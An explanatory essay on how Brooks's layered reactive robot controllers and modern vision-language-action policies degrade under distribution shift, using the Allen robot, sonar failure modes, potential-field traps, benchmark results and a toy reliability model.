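# Graceful degradation of reactive controllers under distribution shift

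## What reactive layered controllers are and what graceful degradation means

A reactive controller is a program or circuit that turns a robot's current sensor readings into motor commands without consulting a stored or predicted model of the world. A layered controller runs several of these side by side on one robot, each handling a different activity, such as avoiding obstacles or wandering. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the best-known design of this type in the mid-1980s. In 1987 he argued that robots of this design would lose ability gradually as their surroundings grew stranger. Engineers call this gradual loss graceful degradation, as opposed to a sudden drop from working well to hardly working at all.

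### The design Brooks opposed

The dominant design for mobile robots at the time followed a fixed sequence. Gat's (1998) history of robot control, *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes its three parts: a sensing system that translates raw sonar or camera data into a world model, a planner that uses the model and a goal to generate a plan, and an execution system that carries out the plan. Information flows one way, from sensors to motors, and every decision relies on the same world model.

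Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, objected to this partly on engineering grounds. Engineers have to build a version of every link in the chain before the robot can run at all, and changing one link later tends to force changes in its neighbours. Gat adds two problems that appear once the robot is moving. Planning takes time, so the world may change before the plan is ready. And if one step has an unexpected result, the robot carries out the remaining steps in a situation they do not fit. Roboticists called the outcome "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to press its emergency stop. In both cases, the robot keeps acting on a stored description that no longer matches the world.

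### The subsumption architecture

Brooks divided the problem by activity instead. His 1986 paper lists eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact with objects, wandering, and exploring, through map-building, to reasoning about how objects behave. The builder makes a complete controller for the lowest level, debugs it on the robot, and never alters it again. The builder then adds the next level as a new layer on top, with its own path from sensing to action. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991; first circulated in 1987) describes the layers in its abstract as "independent and parallel activity producers".

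Each layer is a small network of modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written by 1986. Depending on its state, a module sends a message computed from its inputs, updates one of its few variables, tests a condition and branches, or waits for an event such as a message or the end of a time delay. Messages travel along fixed wires from one module's output to another's input. Modules share no memory and don't acknowledge the messages they receive. An input holds only the latest message, and a new message quite often overwrites one that the module has not yet read.

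A higher layer takes control by interfering with the wires of a lower one, and it can do so in two ways:

- **Suppression** acts on the input side. A message from the higher layer replaces the message that would normally arrive at a lower module, and for a set time it also blocks the usual source.
- **Inhibition** acts on the output side. A message on the inhibiting wire blocks a module's output for a set time. Whatever the module sends during that period is lost, and nothing takes its place.

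In the 1986 version, the designer set a duration for each such connection, and a single message held control for that long. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later scheme in which the higher layer must keep sending messages to stay in control. Each message holds control for only two ticks of the system's clock, and a tick lasted about 0.04 seconds on most of his robots. A higher layer that stops sending therefore loses control in under a tenth of a second, and the lower layer's commands get through again. This is the most concrete form of graceful degradation in the design, but it only helps when the higher layer stops sending. A layer that continues to send messages keeps control even if its commands are bad. The design depends heavily on this mechanism because, as Gat points out, overriding one wire with another is the only way subsumption offers to combine simple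 modules into complex behaviour.

### Allen, a robot with three layers

Allen, the first robot Brooks's group built this way, was a wheeled cylinder about 17 inches across with a ring of twelve sonar sensors around its body. Most of its computing was done off the robot, over a radio link. A sonar sensor sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. Once a second, a module called Sonar collects the twelve readings, throws out invalid ones, and passes on the rest as bearings and distances from the robot. This rough map covers only what the sensors have just registered.

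The bottom layer uses those readings along two paths. A Collide module checks for anything dead ahead and, if it finds something, sends a halt signal that stops forward motion. Meanwhile a Feelforce module treats every echo as if it pushed the robot away, with a strength that falls with the square of the distance. If the i-th echo comes from distance dᵢ in the direction of the unit vector uᵢ, the total push is

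F = −Σ uᵢ / dᵢ²

so an object one metre away counts four times as much as one at two metres. When F grows large enough, a Runaway module orders a turn and a move in that direction. With this layer alone, Allen sits in the middle of an empty space until somebody approaches, then retreats. Two people could herd it through doorways.

The middle layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, a Wander module picks a random heading. An Avoid module adds this heading, as a vector, to the push from Feelforce, and the sum suppresses Runaway's command at the input of the turning module. The robot roughly follows the random heading while steering around obstacles. The bottom layer's halt signal continues to work unchanged.

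The top layer directs the robot to distant places. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a Whenlook module inhibits wandering and starts a search for a long corridor of free space. Brooks intended to use stereo cameras for this search, but the physical robot used sonar. A Pathplan module then sends Avoid a heading towards the chosen place, which replaces the random one. Avoid may push the robot off that heading at any moment without reporting it to the top layer. To correct for this, the top layer adds up the wheel movements, compares the total with the intended path, and issues a new heading. If the wheels slip, the total is wrong and the robot has no way to detect the error.

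That running total is a form of memory, which Brooks's position allows, as he later explained it. Readers often took his slogan in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, "the world is its own best model", to forbid internal representation altogether, but he called that reading invalid. In a passage that *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* reproduces, he says that he had rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit goals inside the machine, but that partial models of the world were acceptable. Allen fits this description because it keeps a tally of its own movement but no record of the room.

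The design was still new when Brooks claimed that its performance would decline gradually. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, he reported running at most three layers on a physical robot and six in simulation. Genghis, the six-legged walking robot he described in 1990, had about eight successive additions, from standing up to following a person. Even so, the expectation of gradual decline was based more on an argument about the design, that each layer depends on only a few features of the world, than on evidence from large layered systems in unfamiliar environments.

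### Learned policies without layers

Much of the recent evidence comes from systems unlike those Brooks designed. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that first learns from images and text on the web and then, with further training on robot data, outputs robot actions. According to Kadam and Parsa's *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most VLAs receive only the current camera images, an instruction and often the robot's current joint positions, and return a short run of upcoming actions. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls most of these policies "primarily reactive" because they do not explicitly predict how different actions would change what happens next. A world-action model (WAM), by contrast, uses the same kinds of input to predict future observations together with actions. A world model alone only predicts,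 and needs some further mechanism for choosing actions before it can control anything (*From World Models to World Action Models*, 2026). The VLA and WAM families overlap, since Kadam and Parsa count a growing set of VLAs that also predict future images or subgoals. A typical VLA resembles Allen in lacking an explicit world model, but it is usually one network in which every action depends on the same internal features, with no separate lower layer that could keep working if the rest failed. Some VLAs pair a slow network with a fast one, but their designers train the two together, and the fast one relies on features from the slow one. Results on VLAs can therefore bear on the part of Brooks's argument about doing without a world model, but hardly at all on the part about independent layers.

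### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which people built, trained or tested a controller and those in which they use it. For Allen, the familiar conditions were a cluttered laboratory and a machine room. For a VLA, they are the scenes, lighting and camera positions in its training data. The task stays the same, because failure at a different task is weak evidence of how the robot handles unfamiliar conditions.

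*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shift by what changes and when, and treats any loss of performance as a possible consequence. Calling a shift "large" because the robot failed would make the degradation curve true by definition, so the size of the shift has to be measured independently of performance, for example in centimetres of displacement or the width of a blur filter. Shifts also differ in timing. A kitchen may be unfamiliar from the start, or somebody may move the cup halfway through the reach. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, tests mid-task changes by comparing policies that get fresh images after the change with policies stuck on the last image before it.

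### Graceful degradation and how to measure it

Brooks required robots to degrade gracefully. Minor changes in the properties of the world should not make a robot's abilities collapse totally, and as the environment changes more and more, those abilities should change gradually. The natural way to check this is to plot performance against the size of the shift, which gives a degradation curve. If the robot meets Brooks's requirement, the curve slopes gently and has no sudden drop.

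An average over all conditions cannot tell the two apart. Here are two invented controllers, with success rates at six sizes of shift:

| Size of shift | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloping controller | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Cliff controller | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The sloping controller never loses more than 0.12 between neighbouring columns, while the cliff controller loses 0.90 in a single step. The cliff controller performs better up to size 3, so an operator who was sure that conditions would never go beyond that should choose it. But tests up to size 3 would not reveal what happens at size 4, whereas the sloping controller's decline shows up in the first test. Good performance and graceful degradation are therefore separate properties, and a controller can have either one alone.

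Two numbers summarise each point on a curve. The absolute drop is the success rate in familiar conditions minus the success rate under the shift. The share kept is the second rate divided by the first. Comparisons between a strong and a weak policy need both numbers, because policies with the same drop can keep different shares. For example, a policy that falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and one that falls from 0.40 to 0.10 both drop by 0.30, but the first keeps two thirds of its success rate and the second keeps a quarter.

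Real curves are messier. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, ran a VLA called GR00T N1.5 on four household tasks in simulation, with three levels of severity for each type of change, which they fixed before running the policy under any of them. Every shifted run had a twin with the same starting scene and random seed and no shift. From a success rate of 0.738 in normal conditions, two of the changes produced these results (the rates for a displaced base and all the shares follow by arithmetic from the published figures):

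| Change | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's base displaced: success rate | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Robot's base displaced: share kept | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Camera images blurred: success rate | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Camera images blurred: share kept | 75% | 30% | 0% |

The same policy degrades fairly gently under one change and collapses under another, so whether a controller degrades gracefully can only be judged for a specified shift. The two changes can't be ranked by steepness, because the levels only order changes of the same type, and a "medium" blur isn't necessarily the same size as a "medium" displacement. Some curves also turn back up. Rotating the external camera produced a drop of zero at the mild level, 0.188 at the medium level and 0.138 at the severe level. With 80 pairs of runs per condition, small differences deserve little weight, and the difference under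 the mild displacement of the base could be due to chance. A drop of zero can also hide changes in individual pairs. Under the mild camera rotation, the outcome changed in 8 of the 80 pairs, four for the worse and four for the better.

Success rates have a deeper problem. Each run counts as a success or a failure, so a gradual decline in the success rate may only mean that every run fails abruptly, but at a different degree of shift. Brooks's requirement was that one robot keep some of its abilities within a run. Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring this by dividing each task into ordered steps and recording how far a run got. Among the runs that failed only because of the blur, average progress fell from 0.36 of the task to 0.22 and then to zero at the severe level, where all 59 failed before completing a single step. Runs that failed because of a displaced base still averaged 0.46,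 0.47 and 0.34 of the task. For a layered robot, the equivalent question is which activities survive. If Allen can no longer find corridors but still wanders without hitting anything, it has degraded gracefully in Brooks's sense, even though a test that counted only arrivals at distant places would score it at zero.

The last measure is how much harm the remaining failures do. A robot that stops in front of a wall does less harm than one that drives into it, though neither gets to the other side. Brooks's 1986 paper reports a failure of the milder kind. When faulty sonar readings led Allen to choose a goal beyond a wall, the pull of the goal and the push of the wall came close to cancelling out, Avoid ignored the tiny movement left over, and the robot sat still. Whenlook then detected that the robot was idle and started a search for another corridor. Gat turned this kind of recovery into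 a design rule. He wrote that low-level controllers should "fail cognizantly", meaning they should detect their own failures so that another part of the system can respond. Allen meets the rule only crudely, since Whenlook responds to a robot that has stopped but cannot respond to one that is still moving in the wrong direction.

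## How a layered controller breaks in unfamiliar surroundings

Allen can easily recover from standing still in front of a wall because its top layer checks whether the robot is idle. Many other failures that the design permits leave the robot moving, so this check misses them. The failures described here follow from the wiring and rules that Brooks published, with one change to the surroundings at a time. Most are derivations rather than reported incidents, but Brooks and other builders observed a few on real robots, and those are credited to them by name.

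### A wall that reads as free space

The common type of sonar sensor times the first echo above a set loudness and discards any later ones, according to *The conventional time-of-flight ultrasonic sensor*. A rough wall scatters some sound back from almost any angle, but a smooth wall acts more like a mirror, so sound that strikes it at a glancing angle bounces onward. The sensor then gets either no echo in time or a late one that returned off another surface. Moravec and Elfes (1984), in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, used sensors from Polaroid, which also made Allen's, and observed that such readings often fell near the sensors' maximum range of 35 feet (10.7 metres).

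Suppose somebody moves Allen from its cluttered laboratory to a corridor with polished walls, and a wall one metre ahead reads as ten metres away. The repulsion from that echo falls from 1 to 0.01, and Collide detects nothing directly ahead and sends no halt signal, so both paths of the bottom layer fail for that direction. Avoid, in the middle layer, also fails because it steers by the same repulsion, while Wander continues to issue headings. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks reported that the top layer's corridor finder usually picked the most distant point in the room. It would therefore tend to select the false ten-metre reading, and Pathplan would then steer the robot at the wall.

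The ring of sensors partly compensates for this. Allen's twelve sensors sit 30 degrees apart, so beside a long flat wall one of them always points within 15 degrees of perpendicular to the wall. If the beams are 30 degrees wide, as Moravec and Elfes report for their sensors, that sensor can still receive an echo, though a very faint one at the beam's edge. Feelforce would then push the robot away from the wall even though Collide had found nothing ahead. This protection can fail when the smooth surface is short, such as a half-open door, because the point that would reflect the sound straight back may lie beyond the surface's edge. Allen would therefore probably lose its halt signal but keep some of its steering between long walls, and it could lose both among half-open doors.

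### One kind of sensor for all three layers

The polished wall can mislead all three layers because all three use sonar. The stereo cameras that Brooks planned for the top layer would have given it a separate source of information, but the bottom two layers would still both have relied on sonar. If one of the twelve sensors breaks, the robot can still detect objects outside a blind wedge of about 30 degrees, but the extra sensors don't help in a room where sonar works badly in every direction.

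A sensor that goes silent does less harm than one that keeps sending useless data. Suppose the Sonar module stops sending messages. In the code Brooks printed, Avoid waits for both a new force and a new heading before it does anything, so without new forces it issues no commands. He did not print the code for Feelforce and Runaway, but if they also wait for new messages, the robot finishes its current movement and stands still. All three layers are then useless, but the robot is fairly harmless once it has stopped. Its last movement is unprotected because Collide has no readings either.

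Now suppose the module works but the room is full of heavy curtains and upholstery, which absorb the sound. The sensors receive no usable echoes, so the Sonar module discards the invalid readings and passes on an empty list of obstacles. Feelforce has nothing to add up and outputs zero, so Avoid follows Wander's random heading unchanged. The robot keeps wandering but no longer avoids obstacles, and it runs into the furniture. The modules that receive the list cannot distinguish this room from an empty hall, where an empty list would be correct. Moravec and Elfes's map avoids this ambiguity by marking each patch of floor as empty, occupied or unknown, whereas Allen's list of obstacles has no equivalent of "unknown".

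### Timing set for a slower place

Allen takes a sonar reading once a second. In that time, a person strolling moves 0.3 metres, and a person walking faster moves 1.5 metres. If the faster walker is two metres away at one reading and half a metre away at the next, the repulsion rises from 0.25 to 4. Until the second reading, the robot acts on the old value, which is sixteen times too small by the end of that second, even though the sensors and the rule are working properly.

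The Turn module adds to the delay. It ignores new headings while the robot is carrying out a movement, so an escape command from Runaway has no effect during that time. The halt signal still gets through during forward motion because it has its own wire, but halting does little to prevent a collision with a person walking towards the robot. Furniture poses no new problem, and wandering and corridor-following go on as before. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* concedes that a fast enough object might hit the robot. Brooks had seen no collisions in several hours of running, but he added that the moving obstacles had "been careful to move slowly". Allen's lack of collisions is therefore weak evidence that it would avoid them in a busy corridor.

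A faster robot has the same problem as a faster pedestrian. If it travels at speed v, takes readings every T seconds and brakes with deceleration a, it may need a distance of

vT + v²/(2a)

to stop for an obstacle that comes into range just after a reading. Doubling the speed doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Brooks described the problem in 1990 for Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that ran a three-layer program. They moved so fast relative to the range of their infrared sensors that the builders had to add active braking.

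How long one layer should block another also depends on the surroundings. The 1986 code sets the time that one command from Avoid blocks Runaway to 20.0, with no unit. If this meant five seconds, to take an invented figure, Runaway would have no influence on the motors for that long after a single command from Avoid. This may never matter among slow-moving colleagues, but somebody walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in five seconds. Under the later two-tick limit, the same person covers about 12 centimetres.

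### Forces that cancel

Allen steers by summing pushes and pulls, which is a potential field method. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, list Brooks's 1986 robot among the implementations of this method. They argue that the method's main problems are inherent in it, not specific to any implementation.

The simplest of these problems takes one line of algebra. Let the goal lie straight behind a wall and pull with a constant force of 1, and let the wall push back with 1/d² at a distance of d metres. The net force towards the goal is

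1 − 1/d²

which is 0.75 at two metres, zero at one metre and −3 at half a metre. The robot approaches, stops one metre from the wall, and returns to that spot if anything nudges it forwards or backwards. Engineers call such a place a local minimum. Every layer is doing its job here, since the bottom one correctly computes the repulsion, the top one correctly sends the direction of the goal, and the middle one correctly adds the two. But the sum is zero, and a controller with no memory of having been stuck will compute zero again at the next reading. Brooks observed this with Allen. A stronger pull only moves the resting point, which for a pull of 4 would be half a metre from the wall.

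A doorway can produce the same result with the goal in plain view. Koren and Borenstein point out that the repulsions from the two sides of an opening add up to a force directed straight back from it. To put numbers on this, place the robot on the centre line, y metres in front of the opening, with a post w metres to either side of that line. Each post pushes with 1/(w² + y²). The sideways parts cancel, and the backward parts add up to

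2y / (w² + y²)^(3/2)

which has its peak, about 0.77/w², at y = w/√2. The robot gets through only if this peak is below the pull of the goal. With a pull of 1, the results are:

| Width of opening (m) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak backward force | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 2.14 | 3.80 |
| Result | Through | Through | Through | Stops 0.8 m short | Stops 1.2 m short | Stops 1.3 m short |

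This robot always passes through openings wider than about 1.75 metres and never through narrower ones. Its performance drops abruptly at that width even though the underlying formula has no sudden jumps. The real Allen did squeeze between closely spaced obstacles on its way to a goal, so its forces evidently suited the gaps in that laboratory. Retuning changes the width at which the robot fails, but the failure is still abrupt. A pull of 4 would get the robot through openings down to about 0.88 metres, but it would also let the robot come twice as close to walls.

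The same method can also make a robot swerve from side to side. For a robot moving almost parallel to a long obstacle, Koren and Borenstein derive the condition for stable motion

N × V × (τ + T) < 1

where V is the speed, τ is the lag of the steering motor, T is the time between sensor samples, and N measures how sharply the commanded direction changes with distance from the obstacle. With inverse-square repulsion and a fixed direction to the goal, N grows as 1/d³. Halving the gap therefore cuts the highest stable speed to an eighth.

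They tested this on CARMEL, a 125-kilogram robot that moved at up to 0.8 metres per second. They switched off its sonar and entered the obstacles by hand, so bad readings cannot explain the results. In a wide corridor, the robot adjusted smoothly to a wall that jutted out. In a narrow corridor, a similar change made it swing until it collided. CARMEL kept a grid of nearby obstacles, which Allen did not, but the equation for the wall's repulsion holds without the grid. The stability condition doesn't carry over to Allen, because it assumes continuous steering and short delays, whereas Allen turned and rolled in separate steps and took readings only once a second. The closest behaviour Brooks reported was Allen overshooting slightly into places where Runaway reacted.

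Koren and Borenstein add that these oscillations are hard to notice in slow robots, and that most researchers at the time worked in simulation. The pair abandoned potential fields for a different method of avoiding obstacles.

### Layers that nobody tested together

Builders never alter the finished bottom layer, but each layer they add changes the situations it has to handle. Allen moves only to get away from things when the bottom layer runs alone, but the top layer drives it across the room towards distant points, so the halt signal has to work more often and after longer runs. A fault in the signal that went unnoticed during debugging could then cause a collision. Tom and Jerry were at greater risk because their third layer drove them towards moving objects and relied on the bottom layer to stop them in time. If the front sensor responds too late to some unfamiliar material, the fault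 may never show in a car that only retreats, but a car that chases objects made of that material will hit them.

Sometimes one layer keeps another from starting. In a foyer where people constantly walk past, Runaway may move Allen so often that it never sits idle long enough to trigger Whenlook's search. The robot then stops exploring, although no part of it is broken. This is graceful in Brooks's sense, since the robot still avoids people, but inspecting the top layer would not reveal a fault.

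Recovery can also repeat the original mistake. Suppose a false reading makes the top layer choose a goal behind a smooth wall, and the robot stalls in front of it. The whenlook module then starts a new search. If the same surface produces the same long reading from the new position, the corridor finder may choose the same goal, and the robot stalls again. A record of failed goals would break the cycle, but Allen does not keep one. Brooks did not report how often the second goal was better than the first.

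In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) acknowledged that behaviour in robots with layered controllers comes partly from indirect interactions between components, and that it is sometimes hard to identify a single part of the system that caused an action. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of layers. Three layers form three pairs, while the eight successive additions to Genghis form 28. Unfamiliar surroundings may cause a conflict between two layers that never conflicted in the laboratory.

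### Silent failure

A silent failure is one in which the controller goes on acting normally because nothing in it registers that its readings have lost their meaning. Allen's failures differ a good deal in this respect:

| Failure | What Allen registers |
|---|---|
| Smooth wall reads as free space | Nothing |
| Room absorbs the sound | Nothing, since an empty hall gives the same empty list |
| Sonar module stops sending | Idle robot |
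| Person moves faster than the readings can follow | A sudden rise in repulsion, up to a second late |
| Attraction and repulsion cancel | Idle robot |
| Robot swerves from side to side | Nothing, since the robot is busy |
| Constant interruptions block the search | Nothing, since the robot is busy |

The first two are the most dangerous because the robot keeps driving without its protection. They go undetected because a reactive controller computes commands from sensor readings without predicting the next one, so it accepts a reading of ten metres as readily as one metre.

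A simple prediction would catch some of these cases. If the sensor reads 1.0 metres to the wall ahead and the robot rolls forward 0.3 metres, the next reading should be about 0.7 metres. A reading of 10 metres differs from the prediction by 9.3 metres, which is enough to justify stopping. The prediction needs only the last reading and a count of wheel turns. It assumes that obstacles stand still, so a person stepping out of the way would set off a false alarm.

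Comparing forecasts with measurements also misses some errors, and better prediction alone does not fix this. If the sensors have registered a wall as free space from the start, the robot forecasts free space, measures free space, and finds no mismatch, because the forecast is based on the same faulty readings. A full world model does not guarantee safety either when an assumption fails. Brooks recounts that Stanford's Cart, an early robot that planned its movements on a stored model, failed when shadows shifted with the sun and corrupted its estimate of its own position.

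### Remedies without a full world model

The simplest remedy is a timeout, which treats the absence of messages as a fault. Allen's successors used one, so a message from a higher layer could override a lower layer for only two ticks. A similar rule could halt the robot whenever no sonar message has arrived for two seconds. Timeouts require a constant stream of messages and are somewhat sensitive to lost ones. If a higher layer's messages get through only every third tick, the lower layer regains control for one tick in three, and the robot may jerk between two commands. Timeouts also don't help when a module sends wrong values on schedule, as in the polished corridor and the curtained room.

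Those two cases call for comparing different kinds of sensor. Flynn (1985), in *Redundant Sensors for Mobile Robot Navigation*, used sonar and infrared together so that each would make up for the other's deficiencies. Brooks summarized her work by saying that sonar measures distance fairly well but over a wide angle, while infrared measures direction very accurately but distance very poorly. Flynn combined the two into a map for path planning, but a layered robot could use a simpler rule and stop whenever infrared detects something ahead and sonar reports free space. This requires a second set of sensors and makes the robot stop more often, because a false detection by either sensor is enough to stop it. The robot also can't tell from the disagreement alone which sensor is wrong. The rule misses any surface that neither sensor detects, such as clear glass at a glancing angle, which lets much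 of the infrared through and deflects the sound.

Filtering one sensor's readings does not reliably correct its errors. Moravec and Elfes improved their map by discarding readings close to the maximum range, but this left the system "slightly myopic", and they had to turn the filter off in very large open spaces. They also averaged repeated readings from the same position, which reduces random scatter but does not remove a steady error. The range filter would not make the robot Allen safer. With inverse-square repulsion, a ten-metre reading contributes 0.01 and a discarded reading contributes zero, and neither would turn the robot away from a wall.

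Progress monitors check results instead of sensor readings. Whenlook is a crude one, and the top layer's running total of wheel movements is another. To detect traps in which the robot keeps moving, such as circling inside a U-shaped obstacle, the monitor would have to measure how much closer to the goal the robot had come over a set period, say the last thirty seconds. Too short a period causes false alarms during slow but legitimate detours, while a longer one delays the detection of real traps. Wheel slip defeats any monitor that counts wheel turns. Once the robot has detected a trap, it still needs a way out. Koren and Borenstein gave up simple escape rules because these tended to produce roundabout paths, and had their monitor call a planner that worked out a new route from the information available. A reactive robot without a map has only the escape rules, such as turning randomly or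 following the wall for a while.

The last resort is a safe stop, in which the robot halts whenever one of these checks fails. A halted robot does nothing useful, and Brooks did not count that as success. In his 1986 requirements, he called for "some modicum of sensible behavior" after a drastic change and specifically ruled out a robot that would "sit in shock". Halting isn't always safe either. Brooks's example of an urgent goal was getting off the railway tracks when a train is coming, and stopping there is the worst option. A stop also depends on some other part of the robot to trigger it. In Allen, that part is Collide, which relies on the same sonar as everything else, so Gat's rule that low-level controllers should detect their own failures is hardest to satisfy here.

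## The argument that separate projections fail less often than one world model

Brooks expected failures that hit every layer at once, as the polished wall does to Allen, to be rare in a layered robot. He gave his reasons in section 5 of *Intelligence without Representation*, and the argument has four steps:

1. Each layer extracts only the features of the world that its own activity requires. Brooks called the result a projection. Allen's bottom layer uses the distance and bearing of nearby objects and ignores what the objects are.
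2. A change in the world alters some features and leaves the rest alone, so it is unlikely to reach every projection.
3. A central world model has to cover everything that any part of the robot may need, so the same change is likely to make it wrong somewhere.
4. As the world grows stranger, a layered robot therefore loses its layers one by one, while a robot that bases every decision on one model fails as a whole.

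In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks called complete internal models of a robot's surroundings impossible to obtain. He also thought them unnecessary, since many of the robot's actions are "quite separable".

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a robot will fail as a whole if its model is wrong somewhere. A footnote by Brooks describes two early robots that planned on stored models. The Stanford Cart supports the inference, because shadows threw off its position estimate, and a robot that plans its path on a map needs its position for nearly every decision. Shakey, built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, counts against it. In some experiments a "gremlin" secretly moved one of the blocks in Shakey's rooms. Shakey did not register the move, and might notice it later only if the block mattered to the subtask in progress. The error in its model could therefore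 disturb only tasks that involved that block.

### A toy model

The argument is about probabilities, which a toy model with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose the world has ten properties. Each of three layers relies on two of them, with no overlap, and fails if either changes. A central model relies on all six and fails if any of them changes. Neither the layers nor the central model relies on the other four. Properties change at random, and none changes more than once.

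There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten properties. Of these pairs, 28 include neither of a given layer's two properties, so that layer survives two changes with probability 28/45, or 0.62. Only 6 pairs include none of the central model's six properties, so it survives with probability 6/45, or 0.13.

| Number of changes | A given layer survives | Central system survives | All three layers fail |
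|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Under these assumptions, Brooks is right. After three changes, the central system has almost certainly failed, while the layered robot still has an average of 1.4 of its three layers working and has lost all three in only one case in fifteen.

However, the layered robot is as likely as the central one to lose some function after a change. The chance that all three layers keep working after one change is also 0.40, because together they rely on the same six properties. But one relevant change stops only a single activity in the layered robot, whereas it stops all three in the central one. Separate projections therefore make degradation more gradual, but the two designs fail equally often at a job that needs all three activities at once.

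### Changing the assumptions

The layers of a real robot are less separate than this. Allen's top layer steers through the middle one, which needs the bottom layer's repulsion. If each layer needs the ones below it, the bottom layer still relies on two properties, but the middle one relies on four and the top one on six. They then survive a single change with probability 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively, so the top activity is no more likely to survive than it is under the central system. A single change also stops all three activities with probability 0.2, which could not happen when the layers were independent.

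Some of the advantage remains, because the bottom layer is still as robust as before. That layer keeps Allen from hitting things, so the activity that matters most for safety tends to fail last. This is a benefit of building upwards from a simple layer, but it is greatest at the bottom layer and shrinks with each layer above it.

The robot is more likely to fail completely if all its layers rely on a common property. Suppose each of the three layers relies on one property of its own and one that they all share, as Allen's layers share sonar. A given layer still survives one change with probability 0.80, so tests of any single layer would give the same results as before. But one change in ten now stops the whole robot, and after three changes the chance of total failure is 0.31 instead of 0.07. The central system now needs only four properties and survives one change with probability 0.60,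 which further narrows the gap between the two designs.

Real-world changes also tend to occur together. Moving a robot from a laboratory to a warehouse may alter the lighting, the floor, the walls and the speed of passers-by all at once. If one move changes five of the ten properties, the original three layers, with no overlap, all fail together with probability 0.40. The central system is certain to fail, since only four properties are irrelevant to it. The layers still do better, but failing completely in about two moves out of five is not gradual degradation.

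The comparison changes most when the central model is modular, meaning that each decision looks up only the entries it needs and an error in one entry doesn't spread to the others. If each of three decisions uses two properties, each decision survives with probability 0.80, 0.62 and 0.47 after one, two and three changes. These figures are the same as those for the layers, so the central model no longer has a disadvantage. The result depends on how many properties each decision uses, regardless of whether the robot keeps them in one place or three. Shakey's block was close to this case, but the Cart's position was an entry that almost every decision used.

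A central model can do better than separate layers if it uses some of its contents to check the rest. Suppose it can detect and correct one wrong property out of six. It then always survives one change, survives two with probability 0.67 and three with probability 0.33. It is more likely to survive than a given layer after one or two changes, but less likely after three. A layer with only two features has little to compare them with, so the narrow projection that protects it from irrelevant changes also makes relevant ones harder to detect. The toy model cannot show whether actual world models correct their errors in this way or spread them, which has to be tested empirically.

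### Do separately built parts fail separately?

The table also depends on the assumption that the layers' failures have no common cause. Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people independently write the same program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority result. If the versions fail independently and each fails once in a thousand runs, a given pair should fail together once in a million runs.

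Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a program to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it counted as finished. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

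Six of the programs never failed, and the worst got 99% of the cases right. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases (by arithmetic from the published figures). The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% level.

Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same cases. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million cases, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. If the two had failed independently, we would expect less than one shared failure, given their individual failure rates.

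Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that 180 degrees means a straight line just as zero does. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Programs with the same mistake did not always fail together, however. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases when precision is limited, but this made programs fail together in only eight cases.

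The 27 programs all did the same job, whereas a robot's layers do different ones. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered for the shared failures was that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. The hard part of finding a corridor differs from the hard part of stopping in front of a chair, so the layers' failures should be less alike than those of the programs. However, the programmers worked apart, while a single group usually builds and debugs all of a robot's layers together and connects them to the same sensors, which could make their failures more alike. The experiment didn't measure how strongly a robot's layers fail together, but it does show that building components separately is poor evidence that they will fail separately.

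Whether parts fail independently also depends on the cause of the failure. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* distinguishes hardware wear, where engineers generally accept that duplicate parts fail independently, from design faults, where independence can't be assumed. In a robot, a burnt-out sonar sensor is a case of wear, but unfamiliar surroundings act more like a design fault, because every layer encounters them at the same time. Hardware can also fail from a common cause. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

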